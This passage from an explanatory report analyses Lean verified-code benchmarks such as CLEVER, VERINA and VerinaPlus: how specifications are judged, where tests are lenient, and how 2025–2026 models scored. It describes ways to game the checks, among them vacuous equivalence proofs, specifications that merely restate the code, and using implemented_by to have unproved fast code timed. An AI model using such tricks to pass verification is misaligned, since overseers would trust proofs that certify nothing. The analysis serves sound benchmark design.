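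The four statements also require less than the task does. "If the result is true, the list is a palindrome" is logically equivalent to "if the list is not a palindrome, the result is not true", and the two statements about the sum are equivalent for the same reason. None of the four requires the result to be `true` when the list is a palindrome with a small enough sum. A function that always returns `false` therefore satisfies the specification as printed, even though it was written by hand, just as the constant 0 satisfied `solve_elections`.

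The specification for problem 53, which asks for the sum of two integers, hides the answer in another way, by requiring `res - x - y = 0` without mentioning `x + y`. A model needs one step of algebra to recover the program. This prevents literal copying, but it tests whether the model can rearrange an equation more than whether it can design an algorithm.

VERINA's rule also has limits. In `singleDigitPrimeFactor`, the task is to find the smallest single-digit prime that divides a number, or return 0 if none does. The reference postcondition restricts the answer to 0, 2, 3, 5 or 7 and states conditions that Lean can evaluate for each candidate. A program could therefore use the specification almost directly as code, by trying all five values and returning the first that meets the conditions. The model would still have to prove that one of the five always works.

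How much a specification reveals about the algorithm depends more on the problem than on the specification's logical form. A specification of sorting can require the output to be in order and contain the same elements as the input, without revealing an algorithm such as quicksort or heapsort. The usual definition of the Fibonacci numbers, however, is already a method for computing them. For such problems, a benchmark can make the algorithm less convenient to copy, but cannot easily remove it from the specification.

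### Code generation in VERINA

VERINA also measures coding without any proof. In its CodeGen task, a model receives the English description and the function signature, sometimes with the reference specification, and writes the function. The benchmark scores the result with its positive tests. For `removeElement`, one test is:

```lean
#guard removeElement (#[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]) (2) (by sorry) == (#[1, 2, 4, 5])
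```

The `#guard` command runs the function and reports an error if the comparison is false. The test uses `sorry` in place of the proof that the index is in range. This is harmless because the test checks only the output and the input is known to be valid.

Tests make it possible to score the code even when no prover can verify it, but they are weaker evidence than a proof. Ye and colleagues ensured that the positive tests execute every line of the reference implementation. A model's program may have different branches, though, and a handful of tests can miss an error in one of them.

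OpenAI's o3 had the best result in 2025, with 72.6 percent of its programs passing. The table shows results for five of the ten models. Its last two columns give the pass rates on problems from Dafny collections and on problems from students' coursework.

| Model, 2025 | Did not compile | Failed a test | Passed | Passed, Dafny problems | Passed, student problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.8% | 1.6% | 72.6% | 75.9% | 68.4% |
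| Claude Opus 4.0 | 30.6% | 2.7% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 51.4% |
| o4-mini | 34.1% | 4.5% | 61.4% | 68.7% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 3.1% | 56.4% | 69.8% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 2.8% | 45.7% | 61.7% | 24.7% |

Nearly all the failures were programs that did not compile. For each of the ten models, more than 90 percent of the programs that compiled also passed the tests, and for o3, 98 percent did. The models usually had a workable algorithm but made mistakes in writing it in Lean. Ye and colleagues found that the main causes were syntax errors and calls to nonexistent library functions. For example, o4-mini had to find the only number in a list that does not appear twice. It correctly planned to combine all the numbers with exclusive-or, an operation on bits that cancels pairs, but called it as `Int.xor`, which Lean's standard library does not have.

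Logical errors were rarer. Another problem gives two lists and, for each number in the first, asks for the first greater number to the right of its position in the second. o4-mini's program uses a flag to record whether the search has reached that position. If the next element is not greater, the program resets the flag and doesn't check the elements after it. With `[1, 2, 3]` and `[3, 2, 1, 4]`, the answer should be `[4, 4, 4]`, but the program finds a greater number only for 1.

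Ye and colleagues also tested whether one part of a verified program helps a model write another. Every model in this experiment wrote better code when it could see the reference specification. They attribute the gain to the models understanding the specification, since the models cannot use it directly as code. That is plausible, because a formal specification settles details that the English may leave vague. But since most failures were compilation errors, the specification may also have helped by showing correct Lean syntax and real library functions for the same data. The experiment does not separate these effects.

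Seeing the reference code did not similarly help models write specifications. GPT-4.1 improved from 42.6 to 43.9 percent, while o4-mini fell from 51.0 to 50.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 45.0 to 43.3. Ye and colleagues suggest that code contains a lot of detail that does not belong in a specification. Replacing the code with a summary of its behaviour raised o4-mini to 53.2 percent but lowered Gemini to 37.3. They also looked for models that had pasted the reference code into their specifications and found none, perhaps because the prompt asked for constraints on the program's behaviour.

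Results generally got worse when Ye and colleagues replaced the reference material with a model's own output. For a developer who starts with only an English description, a generated specification would therefore help less than the reference specifications helped these models.

### What a functional specification leaves open

The specifications in these benchmarks are functional, which means that they relate inputs to outputs and do not restrict how the program gets from one to the other. A very slow program can satisfy them as well as a fast one. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, used VERINA's 189 reference implementations to see how much room this leaves. (Zhe Ye is the first author of both this study and the VERINA paper.)

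For each problem, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, received the reference function f and had to write a faster function f′, together with a Lean proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every valid input x. The reference function served as the specification in place of VERINA's formal specifications. The agent did not see the inputs used for timing.

In a coding benchmark, this would be the most extreme form of leakage, since the specification is a complete program. Here it does no harm, because copying the reference gains no speed. Using the reference as the specification also avoids the work of writing a separate one and the risk of leaving something out. But the new function has to reproduce any bug in the old one, and it has to give the same output even where VERINA's postcondition would accept several.

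The agent found faster, proved replacements for 156 of the 189 functions. For `longestIncreasingSubsequence`, its version ran about 4,468 times faster than the reference on the test inputs. The function computes the length of the longest strictly increasing sequence that can be obtained from a list by deleting elements. The reference considers each element in turn and explores both taking it and skipping it. On an increasing list of length n, this leads to 2ⁿ branches, or more than a million for 20 elements. The agent's version works from the end of the list and stores, for each position, the length of the longest increasing sequence that starts there. It reuses these lengths, so its work grows only with n².

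The proof was the hard part. The reference function keeps track of the last element it took, while the agent's table has an entry for each position in the list. The agent proved that a query to the table gives the same answer as the reference function for every possible last element. GPT-4 used the same technique in the proof about `zip`, with `generalizing xs`.

Other improvements came from mathematics or from the library. The three largest speedups, of up to 128,292 times, came from replacing term-by-term sums with closed formulas, just as n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. For a problem on square roots, the reference tried 1, 2, 3 and so on until the square was too large. The agent called Mathlib's `Nat.sqrt` instead, which made the function 21 times faster.

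Most of the gains were much smaller. The median speedup over all 189 functions was 1.117, counting the unimproved functions as 1. Timing noise alone can produce an apparent speedup of that size. In PIE, an earlier project that the study cites, 500 pairs of identical programs showed an average apparent speedup of 1.12. Ye, Ghai and colleagues reduced this noise by running each pair of functions nine times in alternating order, but their count of 156 improved functions includes every measured speedup above 1. The counts of functions that became more than 1.25 times faster (71) and more than twice as fast (38) are less likely to reflect noise.

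Measuring speed also creates a new way to cheat. Lean's `implemented_by` attribute makes the compiled program run different code from the definition that proofs refer to, so an agent could prove a slow function correct and have a fast, incorrect one timed. The study's checker prohibits such substitutions, added axioms, and a proof method that relies on compiled code instead of the kernel.

The agents also optimised 17 applications that other agents had first translated into Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust. They produced 92 proved rewrites with a geometric mean speedup of 1.864, but the applications as a whole became only 1.120 times faster because much of their running time was spent in code the agents had not changed. Even after optimisation, the applications ran about seven times slower than the original programs on average. The proofs guarantee that each rewrite gives the same results as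 the Lean function it replaced, but the speedups are only measurements on particular inputs. It is also possible to prove bounds on running time in Lean, given a model of how long each operation takes. A program with a better proved bound may still run slower, because such bounds usually leave out constant factors.

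## How a generated specification is judged

A specification is harder to judge than a proof or a program. Lean can confirm that a specification is well formed, but `True` is a well-formed specification for any task, and every program meets it. CLEVER and VERINA therefore compare the model's specification with the reference specification. In CLEVER, the model must prove that the two are equivalent. VERINA's evaluator also attempts a proof, but nearly all its verdicts in 2025 came from tests.

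### Problem 53 and CLEVER's equivalence proof

A CLEVER specification takes a candidate program and an input, and states what the program must return on that input. Two specifications are equivalent if exactly the same programs meet them. After writing its specification, the model receives the hidden reference specification and must prove a theorem stating that the two are equivalent. Thakur and colleagues call this proof an isomorphism proof.

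For problem 53, the sum of two integers, these are the reference and a specification that a model wrote:

```lean
-- the reference
def problem_spec (impl : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  let spec (res : Int) := res - x - y = 0
  ∃ result, impl x y = result ∧ spec result

-- the model's version
def generated_spec (impl : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  impl x y = x + y
```

The reference's last line follows CLEVER's usual template and adds only that the program returns something, which is true of any ordinary Lean function. The model's version states the sum directly. A shortened version of the isomorphism proof looks like this:

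```lean
theorem spec_isomorphism : ∀ impl,
    (∀ x y, problem_spec impl x y) ↔ (∀ x y, generated_spec impl x y) := by
  intro impl
  constructor
  · intro h x y
    obtain ⟨result, h₁, h₂⟩ :
        ∃ result, impl x y = result ∧ result - x - y = 0 := h x y
    show impl x y = x + y
    omega
  · intro h x y
    show ∃ result, impl x y = result ∧ result - x - y = 0
    exact ⟨x + y, h x y, by omega⟩
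```

The proof begins with an arbitrary program `impl`, and `constructor` splits the equivalence into two implications. The first assumes that `impl` meets the reference on all inputs, and the goal is to show that it also meets the model's version. By this assumption, for any `x` and `y`, `impl` returns a `result` that satisfies `result - x - y = 0`. The tactic `omega`, which handles linear integer arithmetic, then proves that `impl x y` equals `x + y`.

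The second implication assumes that `impl` meets the model's version, and the goal is to produce a result that satisfies the reference. The proof uses `x + y` as the result. The assumption `h x y` shows that `impl` returns this value, and `omega` proves that `x + y - x - y` is 0.

The two directions catch opposite mistakes. Suppose the model had written only `impl x y = impl y x`. The first direction would still succeed because addition meets this condition, but the second would fail because multiplication meets it too. If the model had instead also required that the result never be negative, the first direction would fail, since addition gives -2 when `x` and `y` are both -1.

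In 2025, the models rarely completed such a proof. Thakur and colleagues gave each model 600 seconds per problem for all of CLEVER's steps, including the code and its correctness proof. GPT-4o with COPRA, an agent that searches for Lean proofs, had the best result, with 3 certified specifications out of 161. Every other combination of model and method certified one or two, although between 71 and 87 percent of the specifications compiled.

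Even a correct specification counts as a failure unless the model proves it equivalent to the reference. The 3 of 161 is therefore a lower bound on the number of correct specifications, and the true number may be much higher. The successful isomorphism proofs were 16 to 45 lines long, and on average they were longer than the successful correctness proofs.

### Soundness and completeness in VERINA

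VERINA judges the precondition and the postcondition separately. Let P and Q be the reference precondition and postcondition, P′ and Q′ the model's versions, x the inputs and y the output. Ye and colleagues define four properties:

- P′ is sound if P(x) ⇒ P′(x) for all x.
- P′ is complete if P′(x) ⇒ P(x) for all x.
- Q′ is sound if P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) for all x and y.
- Q′ is complete if P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y) for all x and y.

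A sound specification admits only correct programs, and a complete one admits all of them. A generated postcondition Q′ is sound if it accepts no output that the reference rejects, and complete if it accepts every output that the reference accepts. Both conditions apply only to inputs that satisfy the precondition P, because the program does not have to handle any others.

The formulas for preconditions require a sound P′ to accept every input that the reference accepts, because a precondition limits the inputs a program is responsible for. Each input that P′ accepts is one more that the program has to get right, so a wider precondition leaves fewer acceptable programs. If P′ excludes an input that the reference accepts, a program may return anything on that input and still meet the specification. The specification is then unsound because it allows incorrect programs.

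The reference precondition for the `removeElement` problem is `k < s.size`. Suppose the model writes `k < s.size - 1` instead. For the array `#[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`, this admits the indices 0 to 3 but not 4. A program could delete correctly at the first four positions, return an empty array when asked to delete the last element, and still meet the specification. The precondition is therefore unsound, and a positive test with `k` equal to 4 exposes the error. It is complete, however, because it admits no input that the reference rejects.

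Now suppose the model writes `k < s.size + 1`, which admits 5 as well as every legal index. This precondition is sound but incomplete, and the negative test with `k` equal to 5 exposes the error. Admitting 5 also makes the specification impossible for any program to meet. At index 5, the reference postcondition requires a four-element result that agrees with the input at every position before 5. That includes position 4, where the input holds the value 5. A four-element array has no position 4, so Lean's `res[4]!` evaluates to the default value 0, and no output satisfies the postcondition.

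Models made similar mistakes in practice. In one VERINA problem, `k` may be at most the number of distinct elements in a list. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote "less than" instead of "at most", and a test with the list `[5]` and `k` equal to 1 showed that the precondition was unsound. In another problem, according to its description, neither of two lists contains repeated numbers and the first is a subset of the second. o4-mini used `True` as the precondition, and a test with `[1, 1]` as the first list showed that it was incomplete.

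Judging the precondition and postcondition separately can also penalise a specification that is correct as a whole. For `removeElement`, a model could use `True` as the precondition and begin the postcondition with "if `k < s.size`, then". This specification would accept exactly the same programs as the reference, but its precondition would be incomplete under VERINA's formula. The prompt's instruction to make the precondition "as permissive as possible" may even encourage models to write specifications this way. CLEVER's theorem compares whole specifications, so the result does not depend on how a model divides the conditions.

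### How the evaluator reaches a verdict

VERINA's evaluator takes each of the four formulas and works through these steps:

1. A language model tries to prove the formula. If Lean accepts the proof, the property holds for all inputs and the matter is settled.
2. If no proof succeeds, the evaluator checks the formula on the benchmark's test cases. Lean's `decide` procedure evaluates the model's condition on the concrete values where it can.
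3. Sometimes the condition still contains a "for all" or "there exists" that Lean cannot evaluate. The evaluator then uses Plausible, the testing tool from the FVAPPS pipeline, to try up to 1,000 generated cases.
4. The evaluator runs the same checks on the negation of the formula. If only one of the two runs gives a definite answer, it uses that answer.

The tests in the second step are simple because Ye and colleagues had already confirmed that the reference specification passes them. The evaluator only has to see how the model's version handles examples whose status it knows:

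| Property | What the test requires |
|---|---|
| P′ is sound | P′ accepts the inputs of every positive test |
| P′ is complete | P′ rejects every input that violates the reference precondition |
| Q′ is sound | Q′ rejects every wrong output |
| Q′ is complete | Q′ accepts every correct output |

A postcondition for `removeElement` might omit the clause about positions from `k` onwards. With `k` equal to 2, it accepts the correct output `#[1, 2, 4, 5]`, so it passes the completeness test. But it is unsound, because it also accepts the wrong output `#[1, 2, 4, 4]`, which has the right length and first two elements.

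A counterexample proves that a property does not hold, but a property that passes every test only gets the verdict "might hold". If Lean cannot evaluate the condition and Plausible finds nothing decisive, the evaluator returns "unknown". This happened with o4-mini's postcondition for the longest increasing subsequence, which makes a claim about every possible list of integers, so there are infinitely many lists to check even when the input and output are fixed. More random testing helps little in such cases. When Ye and colleagues doubled the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 cases, o4-mini's share of unknown verdicts stayed at 7.2 percent.

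The main score treats "unknown" as a failure, which makes it a lower bound. Counting the unknown cases as successes gives the upper bound.

Ye and colleagues criticise CLEVER for needing a reference specification, because a developer who already has a good one has little reason to generate another. The same objection applies to VERINA's formulas, which contain P and Q. It applies less to the tests, which need only examples of valid and invalid inputs and of right and wrong outputs. A developer who cannot write a formal specification may still be able to supply these examples.

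### The 2025 results compared

The best model on VERINA, o3, wrote a sound and complete specification 52.3 percent of the time. The table gives five models' overall scores and their scores for each half of the specification.

| Model, 2025 | Whole specification sound and complete | Precondition sound / complete | Postcondition sound / complete | Postcondition did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
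| o3 | 52.3% | 88.7% / 82.0% | 60.2% / 57.1% | 23.1% |
| o4-mini | 51.0% | 91.0% / 82.1% | 58.5% / 55.6% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 81.4% / 79.4% | 50.4% / 47.5% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.6% | 70.7% / 69.1% | 49.2% / 43.1% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.6% | 84.4% / 84.5% | 53.9% / 48.2% | 30.6% |

Preconditions were easier, as one would expect, since many of them are a single inequality or just `True`. Postconditions failed mostly because they did not compile or the evaluator could not decide whether they were sound and complete. The tests found a counterexample to soundness for only 1.8 percent of o3's postconditions and to completeness for 2.3 percent. Either o3 rarely misstated a task once its Lean compiled, or the tests missed many of its mistakes.

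The difference between 52.3 percent on VERINA and less than 2 percent on CLEVER comes largely from how the two benchmarks judge specifications. Ye and colleagues had o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 try to prove that generated specifications were sound and complete. o4-mini could prove this for 3.7 percent of its own specifications, whereas 51.0 percent passed the tests. Claude did no better as a prover. If VERINA had accepted only proofs, as CLEVER does, its scores would have been within a few points of CLEVER's. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks use different problems and time limits.

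To find out which method was right when they disagreed, Ye and colleagues inspected 20 randomly chosen specifications that had passed the tests but had no proof. They judged all 20 correct. This is good evidence that the provers were missing many correct specifications, but the sample is too small to show that the tests are reliable. Even if 14 percent of such specifications were wrong, about one in twenty samples of this size would contain only correct ones.

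By 2026, finding the proof was no longer the main obstacle on CLEVER. In the first run by Sosso and colleagues, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 completed isomorphism proofs for 59 of the 161 problems and ran out of time on 4. For the other 98, it argued that the generated and reference specifications were not equivalent, usually because the reference was wrong or reflected a different reading of the description. More runs with other prompts raised the number of completed proofs to 67.

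### Equivalence between impossible specifications

An accepted isomorphism proof can also be worthless. With f for the program, x for its input, and P and Q now standing for two whole specifications, CLEVER's theorem has this form:

∀ f, (∀ x, P(f, x)) ↔ (∀ x, Q(f, x))

"For all x" appears separately on each side of the equivalence. If P and Q each have even one input for which no output is acceptable, no program can meet either specification on every input, so both sides are false for every f. Two false statements are logically equivalent, so the theorem holds regardless of what P and Q require on other inputs.

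Suppose, for illustration, that the task is to return the largest element of a list. The author of the reference forgets to exclude the empty list, and the model makes the same oversight but also confuses the largest element with the smallest:

```lean
-- reference: the largest element
def ref_spec (f : List Int → Int) (xs : List Int) : Prop :=
  f xs ∈ xs ∧ ∀ a ∈ xs, a ≤ f xs

-- model: the smallest element
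def gen_spec (f : List Int → Int) (xs : List Int) : Prop :=
  f xs ∈ xs ∧ ∀ a ∈ xs, f xs ≤ a

theorem spec_isomorphism : ∀ f,
    (∀ xs, ref_spec f xs) ↔ (∀ xs, gen_spec f xs) := by
  intro f
  constructor
  · intro h
    exact absurd (h []).1 (by simp)
  · intro h
    exact absurd (h []).1 (by simp)
```

Both specifications require the result to be an element of the list, which is impossible for `[]`. Each direction of the proof assumes that `f` meets one specification on all inputs, applies that assumption to the empty list, and derives a contradiction, from which the other specification follows. The proof never uses the difference between largest and smallest, yet CLEVER would certify the model's specification as equivalent to the reference.

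Sosso and colleagues identified this flaw after Claude had proved two such equivalences, on problems 67 and 160. In both cases the benchmark's own material was faulty, necessarily so, because the theorem can hold vacuously only if no program meets the reference. The flaw therefore does not allow a model to get a bad specification accepted when the reference is good.

Sosso and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to compare the specifications input by input:

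∀ f x, P(f, x) ↔ Q(f, x)

The example above would fail this test at the list `[3, 5]`, where an output of 5 satisfies the reference specification but not the model's. VERINA's formulas already work this way because they compare individual inputs and outputs.

For CLEVER, though, the stricter theorem would reject some equivalent specifications, because a CLEVER specification may refer to the program's results on other inputs. The first of the two Fibonacci specifications does this. At position 5 it requires f(5) = f(3) + f(4), while the second requires f(5) to be the fifth Fibonacci number, 5. Exactly the same programs meet both specifications on all inputs. But a function with f(3) = f(4) = 0 and f(5) = 5 meets only the second at position 5, so the two are not equivalent at that input alone. Specifications written for the stricter theorem would have to mention only the output for the current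 input.

The other remedy is to require a witness, a program proved to meet each specification, which shows that both specifications can be satisfied. CLEVER's second stage already provides most of this, because the model has to prove that its implementation meets the reference specification. Once it does, the isomorphism proof shows that the same program meets the generated specification. A vacuous equivalence can therefore raise CLEVER's specification score, but it cannot produce an end-to-end success.

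### VerinaPlus and the limits of small test suites

VERINA's verdict on a specification depends on which tests the benchmark includes. Suppose a model adds a clause to the `removeElement` postcondition that requires the result to be in increasing order. The clause is wrong because deleting the last element of `#[3, 1, 2]` leaves `#[3, 1]`. But the tests in the published example use only the array `#[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`, which stays in order whichever element the program removes. The postcondition therefore still accepts every correct output in those tests, and an extra clause cannot make it accept a wrong one, so the tests would not reveal the error.

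Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriScale*, measured how much difference better tests make. They built two larger test suites for the same 189 problems, VerinaPlus and a reduced version, VerinaLite. They first had GPT-5.3-Codex write inputs for each problem, then altered those inputs at random, for example by deleting a list element or slightly changing a number. They used the reference precondition to separate valid from invalid inputs, and the reference implementation to compute the right output for each valid input.

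The wrong outputs had to be chosen more carefully, because even a poor specification will reject an obviously absurd answer. Bai and colleagues had six older models write specifications for the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex then wrote programs that met these specifications but did the wrong thing, much as the constant function did for `solve_elections`. Any output that differed from the reference output but satisfied the generated postcondition became a new negative test. When GPT-5.3-Codex found no way to exploit a specification, the procedure removed conditions from the reference specification to make an easier target. The resulting tests target errors that language models actually make.

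| | VERINA | VerinaPlus | VerinaLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct input-output pairs per problem | 5.89 | 370.07 | 52.34 |
| Wrong outputs per problem | 12.69 | 1,114.01 | 202.35 |
| Invalid inputs per problem | 0.65 | 119.00 | 15.80 |
| Average time to score a model's specifications | 1,032 s | 1,860 s | 1,427 s |

All eight models in the experiment scored lower with the larger suites. GPT-5.5, the best on the original tests, fell from 68.78 to 44.44 percent on specifications. In other words, 130 of its 189 specifications passed VERINA's tests, and only 84 passed those of VerinaPlus. Bai and colleagues call this a relative reduction of 24.34 percent, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is 35 percent, so more than a third of the specifications that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. (These scores are not directly comparable with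 those from 2025, because the models no longer received two solved examples.)

GPT-5.5's code score fell less, from 96.83 to 86.24 percent. Bai and colleagues conclude that writing sound and complete specifications is fundamentally harder than writing code. That may be true, but they designed the wrong outputs to get past faulty specifications, while the code tests are mostly altered inputs. Some of the difference between the two drops may therefore reflect more effective tests for specifications.

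Some of the 46 specifications that failed only the new tests may also have been correct. As Bai and colleagues describe it, the procedure treats an output as wrong if it differs from the reference implementation's. That is reasonable for most tasks, but some have several right answers. If a task asks for any position of a number in a list, the reference program might return the first position and another program the last. A correct specification would accept both and might fail a test for doing so. The fall from 68.78 to 44.44 percent is strong evidence that the original tests were too lenient, but the lower figure is not necessarily GPT-5.5's true success rate.

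The larger suites also produce fewer "unknown" verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7 scores between 64.55 and 77.78 percent on VERINA, depending on how unknown cases are counted, and between 45.50 and 50.26 percent on VerinaPlus. Bai and colleagues present this narrower range as a gain in reliability. The gain comes from rejections, though, because additional tests can refute a doubtful specification but cannot confirm it, no matter how many it passes.

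VerinaLite keeps the tests that best distinguish right programs from wrong ones. The reduction procedure repeatedly picks the input that exposes the most wrong programs not yet caught. For insertion sort, Bai and colleagues had seven wrong programs, and the input `[0, -1, -2, -3, -4]` exposes six of them. The seventh reverses its input, which correctly sorts this descending list, so the suite needs another input to catch it. Scores on VerinaLite were close to those on VerinaPlus and took less computing time.

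VerinaPlus takes its valid inputs from the reference precondition and its correct outputs from the reference implementation, so adding tests does not help if the reference is wrong. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kafle and colleagues, 2026) uses property-based testing to look for errors in the reference specifications. It tests whether each precondition and postcondition is sound, and whether a specification allows more than one output for the same input, which can be a sign that a condition is missing. This testing found 13 faulty specifications in VERINA in 9 minutes, while checking equivalence with Aristotle, an automated theorem prover, took about 8 hours. With Aristotle's help, the total rose to 16 of 189. VERINA's developers acknowledged and addressed 15 of them, and the last was still under review.

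## Combining the stages into one end-to-end score

An end-to-end score counts a problem as solved only if a model, starting from the English description, produces an acceptable specification, a working implementation and a correctness proof. CLEVER and VERINA both report such a score, but they combine the stages differently. Models scored close to zero on both in 2025.

### CLEVER's four steps

Each step uses whatever the earlier ones have left of CLEVER's 600 seconds per problem:

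1. The model writes a specification, and retries until Lean compiles one.
2. It tries to prove that this specification is equivalent to the reference.
3. It writes an implementation, which has to compile and pass sample tests adapted from HumanEval.
4. It tries to prove that the implementation meets the reference specification.

Thakur and colleagues chose a time limit to compare methods that differ in model size and speed. A problem counts as solved if Lean accepts both proofs within that limit.

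The weakness of the first step is that retrying stops at the first specification that compiles, even if it is wrong, and the procedure never returns to this step. A model that misreads the task will therefore use the rest of its time trying to prove a false equivalence. The sample tests in the third step offer some protection against the same mistake in the code.

The published procedure also stops when the equivalence proof fails. If the experiments had followed it, no method could have had more certified implementations than certified specifications. But Claude 3.7 had 14 certified implementations and 2 certified specifications in one configuration, so Thakur and colleagues seem to have scored the two halves separately. It is unclear whether each half had the full 600 seconds.

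### VERINA's three task combinations

VERINA's separate tasks for code, specifications and proofs can be joined in several ways. Ye and colleagues describe three:

- **Specification-guided code generation.** The model receives the reference specification, writes code and proves that the code meets the specification. FVAPPS has the same form.
- **Specification inference from code.** The model receives finished code, writes a specification for it and proves that the two agree. A developer might use this to verify an existing program.
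- **End-to-end verifiable code generation.** The model receives only the description and the function signature. It writes the code and the specification independently of each other, then proves that its code meets the reference specification.

Inferring a specification from code is risky if the code has a bug, because the model may describe what the program does instead of what it should do. The proof would then certify the buggy code as correct. VERINA protects against this by supplying reference code for the task, but a developer with an untested program can't assume that the code is correct.

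Ye and colleagues report two scores for the end-to-end task. The first requires the code to pass its tests and the specification to pass the evaluator. The second also requires the proof to pass.

A success on CLEVER establishes more than a success on VERINA, because CLEVER's equivalence proof guarantees that the code also meets the model's own specification. VERINA usually checks the model's specification with tests instead.

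### Why the code has to meet the reference specification

It might seem more natural to ask for a proof that the code meets the model's own specification. But then a model could succeed by making the same mistake twice. Suppose it misreads `removeElement` as a request to drop the last element of the array:

```lean
def removeElement (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Array Int := s.pop

def my_post (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) (res : Array Int) : Prop :=
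  res = s.pop

theorem my_spec (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) :
    my_post s k (removeElement s k) := by
  simp [my_post, removeElement]
```

The proof is valid and takes one line, because the specification repeats the code. Even a model that understood the task could use this trick to avoid writing a real proof. Ye and colleagues therefore require a proof against the reference.

Thakur and colleagues have a different reason. They want to score the implementation independently of the specification, so a model that writes a poor specification can still earn credit for code that provably meets the reference specification.

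Mistakes in the reference specification become part of what a submission must satisfy. CLEVER's problem 139 asks for the product n! × (n − 1)! × … × 1!. For positive n, the reference requires the result divided by n! to equal the program's result for n − 1. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so for n = 2 the reference accepts 3 as well as the correct answer, 2. A program that returns 3 there could still earn a certificate.

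### The end-to-end results of 2025

Thakur and colleagues tested two kinds of method on CLEVER. In the few-shot method, the model was given one or two solved examples and wrote every part directly, including complete proofs. The other method generated the specification and code in the same way but used COPRA for both proofs. COPRA prompts a language model for one tactic at a time, and each prompt contains the remaining goals, the steps so far, the tactics that failed and Lean's latest error message.

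An example in COPRA's prompt uses a function `impl` that should return the absolute value of an integer. For a negative `x`, one goal is to prove `impl (-x) = impl x`. The arithmetic tactic `linarith` fails because the available facts describe `impl x` but not `impl (-x)`. The next tactic supplies the missing fact by applying the generated specification to `-x`.

The table shows how many of the 161 problems each method got through at each stage:

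| Method, 2025 | Specification compiled | Specification certified | Code compiled and passed sample tests | Code certified | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 84.5% | 1 | 68.3% | 1 | 0 |
| o4-mini, few-shot | 82.6% | 2 | 83.2% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7, few-shot | 87.0% | 1 | 65.2% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, few-shot | 71.4% | 1 | 60.9% | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4o with COPRA | 76.4% | 3 | 68.3% | 6 | 1 |
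| Claude 3.7 with COPRA | 81.4% | 2 | 65.2% | 14 | 1 |

Most of the specifications and programs compiled, but very few led to a proof. Claude 3.7 with COPRA had 105 programs that compiled and passed the sample tests, and proved 14 of them correct. These 14 include every problem on which any other method succeeded at this stage, so the 36 correctness proofs in the table cover only 14 different problems.

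Problem 53, the sum of two integers, was the only problem that any method solved end to end. Standard tactics such as `simp` and `ring` complete most of both proofs.

A score of 1 in 161 is also too imprecise to rank methods. If the problems are a random sample of similar tasks, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from almost zero to about 3.4 percent. GPT-4o's score of zero is therefore no real evidence that it was worse than the others.

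The benchmark's public ranking, *CLEVER Leaderboard*, lists two further methods. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 20b, used with COPRA, also solved only problem 53. GPT-5 mini wrote code for Kimina Prover, a specialised proving model, and the pair solved nothing end to end. Six of the eight entries are tied at one problem, so the leaderboard orders them by the total number of proofs from both stages. These scores are now well out of date. Sosso and colleagues report that agents had solved up to 59 of the 161 problems by 2026.

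On VERINA, o3 had the best combined score for code and specifications, at 41.2 percent. With the proof included, o3 and o4-mini tied for the best score at 3.2 percent, which is about 30 successes each in 945 attempts (five per problem).

The two benchmarks' scores are not directly comparable because only CLEVER allowed retries. Even so, CLEVER's scores were lower, probably in part because it also requires a proof for the specification.

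### Where o3 lost most of its attempts on VERINA

The scores for each task can show which part kept the end-to-end rate low. On the individual tasks, o3's success rates were 72.6 percent for code, 52.3 percent for specifications and 4.9 percent for proofs.

Two success rates do not determine how often both tasks succeed together. If the rates are p and q, the joint rate can be as low as p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and as high as the smaller of the two. For o3's code and specifications, the possible range is 24.9 to 52.3 percent. If success at one task had no connection with success at the other, the joint rate would be the product:

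0.726 × 0.523 = 0.380, or 38.0 percent

The observed joint rate was 41.2 percent, slightly higher than the expected rate. Differences in difficulty between problems would raise the joint rate, since an easy problem helps with both tasks. o3 wrote better code on the problems from Dafny collections than on those from students' coursework, and its postconditions were complete far more often on the Dafny problems (70.6 against 39.5 percent). But accounting for the difference between these two groups would raise the expected joint rate by less than one percentage point. The rest of the gap may come from differences in difficulty within each group or from chance.

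The loss at the proof stage is much larger. When o3 got both the code and the specification right, it also produced a valid proof only 7.8 percent of the time (3.2/41.2). This is somewhat better than its 4.9 percent on the separate proof task, probably because the problems it could code and specify were also easier to prove.

If o3 could prove every correct program but was otherwise no better, its end-to-end rate would rise from 3.2 to 41.2 percent. If it instead wrote perfect code and specifications but was no better at proofs, the rate would rise only to about 4.9 percent. These estimates are rough because the separate proof task uses the benchmark's reference code, while in the end-to-end task the model has to verify its own program, which may be easier or harder to reason about. The gap between the two estimates is still large enough to support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that proofs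 were the bottleneck.

The same exercise gives a different result for CLEVER, where both halves depend on a proof. Claude 3.7 with COPRA would have solved 14 problems (8.7 percent) if every specification had been certified, but 2 if every implementation had been certified. The equivalence proof therefore limited this method's score more than the correctness proof did.

### Whether easy specifications have hard correctness proofs

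Thakur and colleagues instead attribute CLEVER's low end-to-end scores largely to what they call mismatch. They say that problems whose specifications are easy to certify often have especially hard correctness proofs, and vice versa. Success at both stages would then be rarer than you would expect from the separate scores.

Claude 3.7 with COPRA offers the best chance to test this, because it certified the most implementations. If its 2 certified specifications and 14 certified implementations fell on the 161 problems independently, the expected number of problems with both would be:

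2 × 14 / 161 = 0.17

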